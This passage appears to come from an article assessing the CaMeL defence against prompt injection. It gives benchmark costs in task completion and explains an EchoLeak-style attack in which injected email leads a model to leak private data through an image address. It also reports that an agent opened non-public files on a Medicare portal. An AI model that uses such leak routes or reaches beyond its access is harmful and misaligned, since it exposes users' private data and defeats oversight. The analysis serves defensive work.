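On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. This figure excludes tasks that no agent could complete as written. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for those two. One source of difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. The researchers had to add each tool's output format to the tool's description before the agents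 could work reasonably well.

This is a lot to give up for a company that uses GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that the model is immune, since attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model tried in large-scale tests. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Using it is easier to justify for an agent that makes payments than for one that drafts text for a person to check.

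The tests also ran without security policies, so they show only how well CaMeL protects the plan. They don't measure how well policies would stop an attacker from changing a recipient or an amount, or how many legitimate calls such policies would block.

Those policies would matter in a case like EchoLeak. CaMeL could keep the attacker's email from changing the plan, but the quarantined model would still read that email alongside private documents and write the answer. If the answer contained an image whose address included private data, the browser would leak the data by loading the image, without changing the plan. The host would have to treat displaying an answer as sending data, and either check the addresses in it or refuse to load outside images.

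Neither system would have stopped the Drift thieves, who used the stolen tokens without going through an agent. Checks apply only to requests that pass through them. This limit also matters for agents that find their own way to data. In September 2026, for example, SBS News reported that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal that June.
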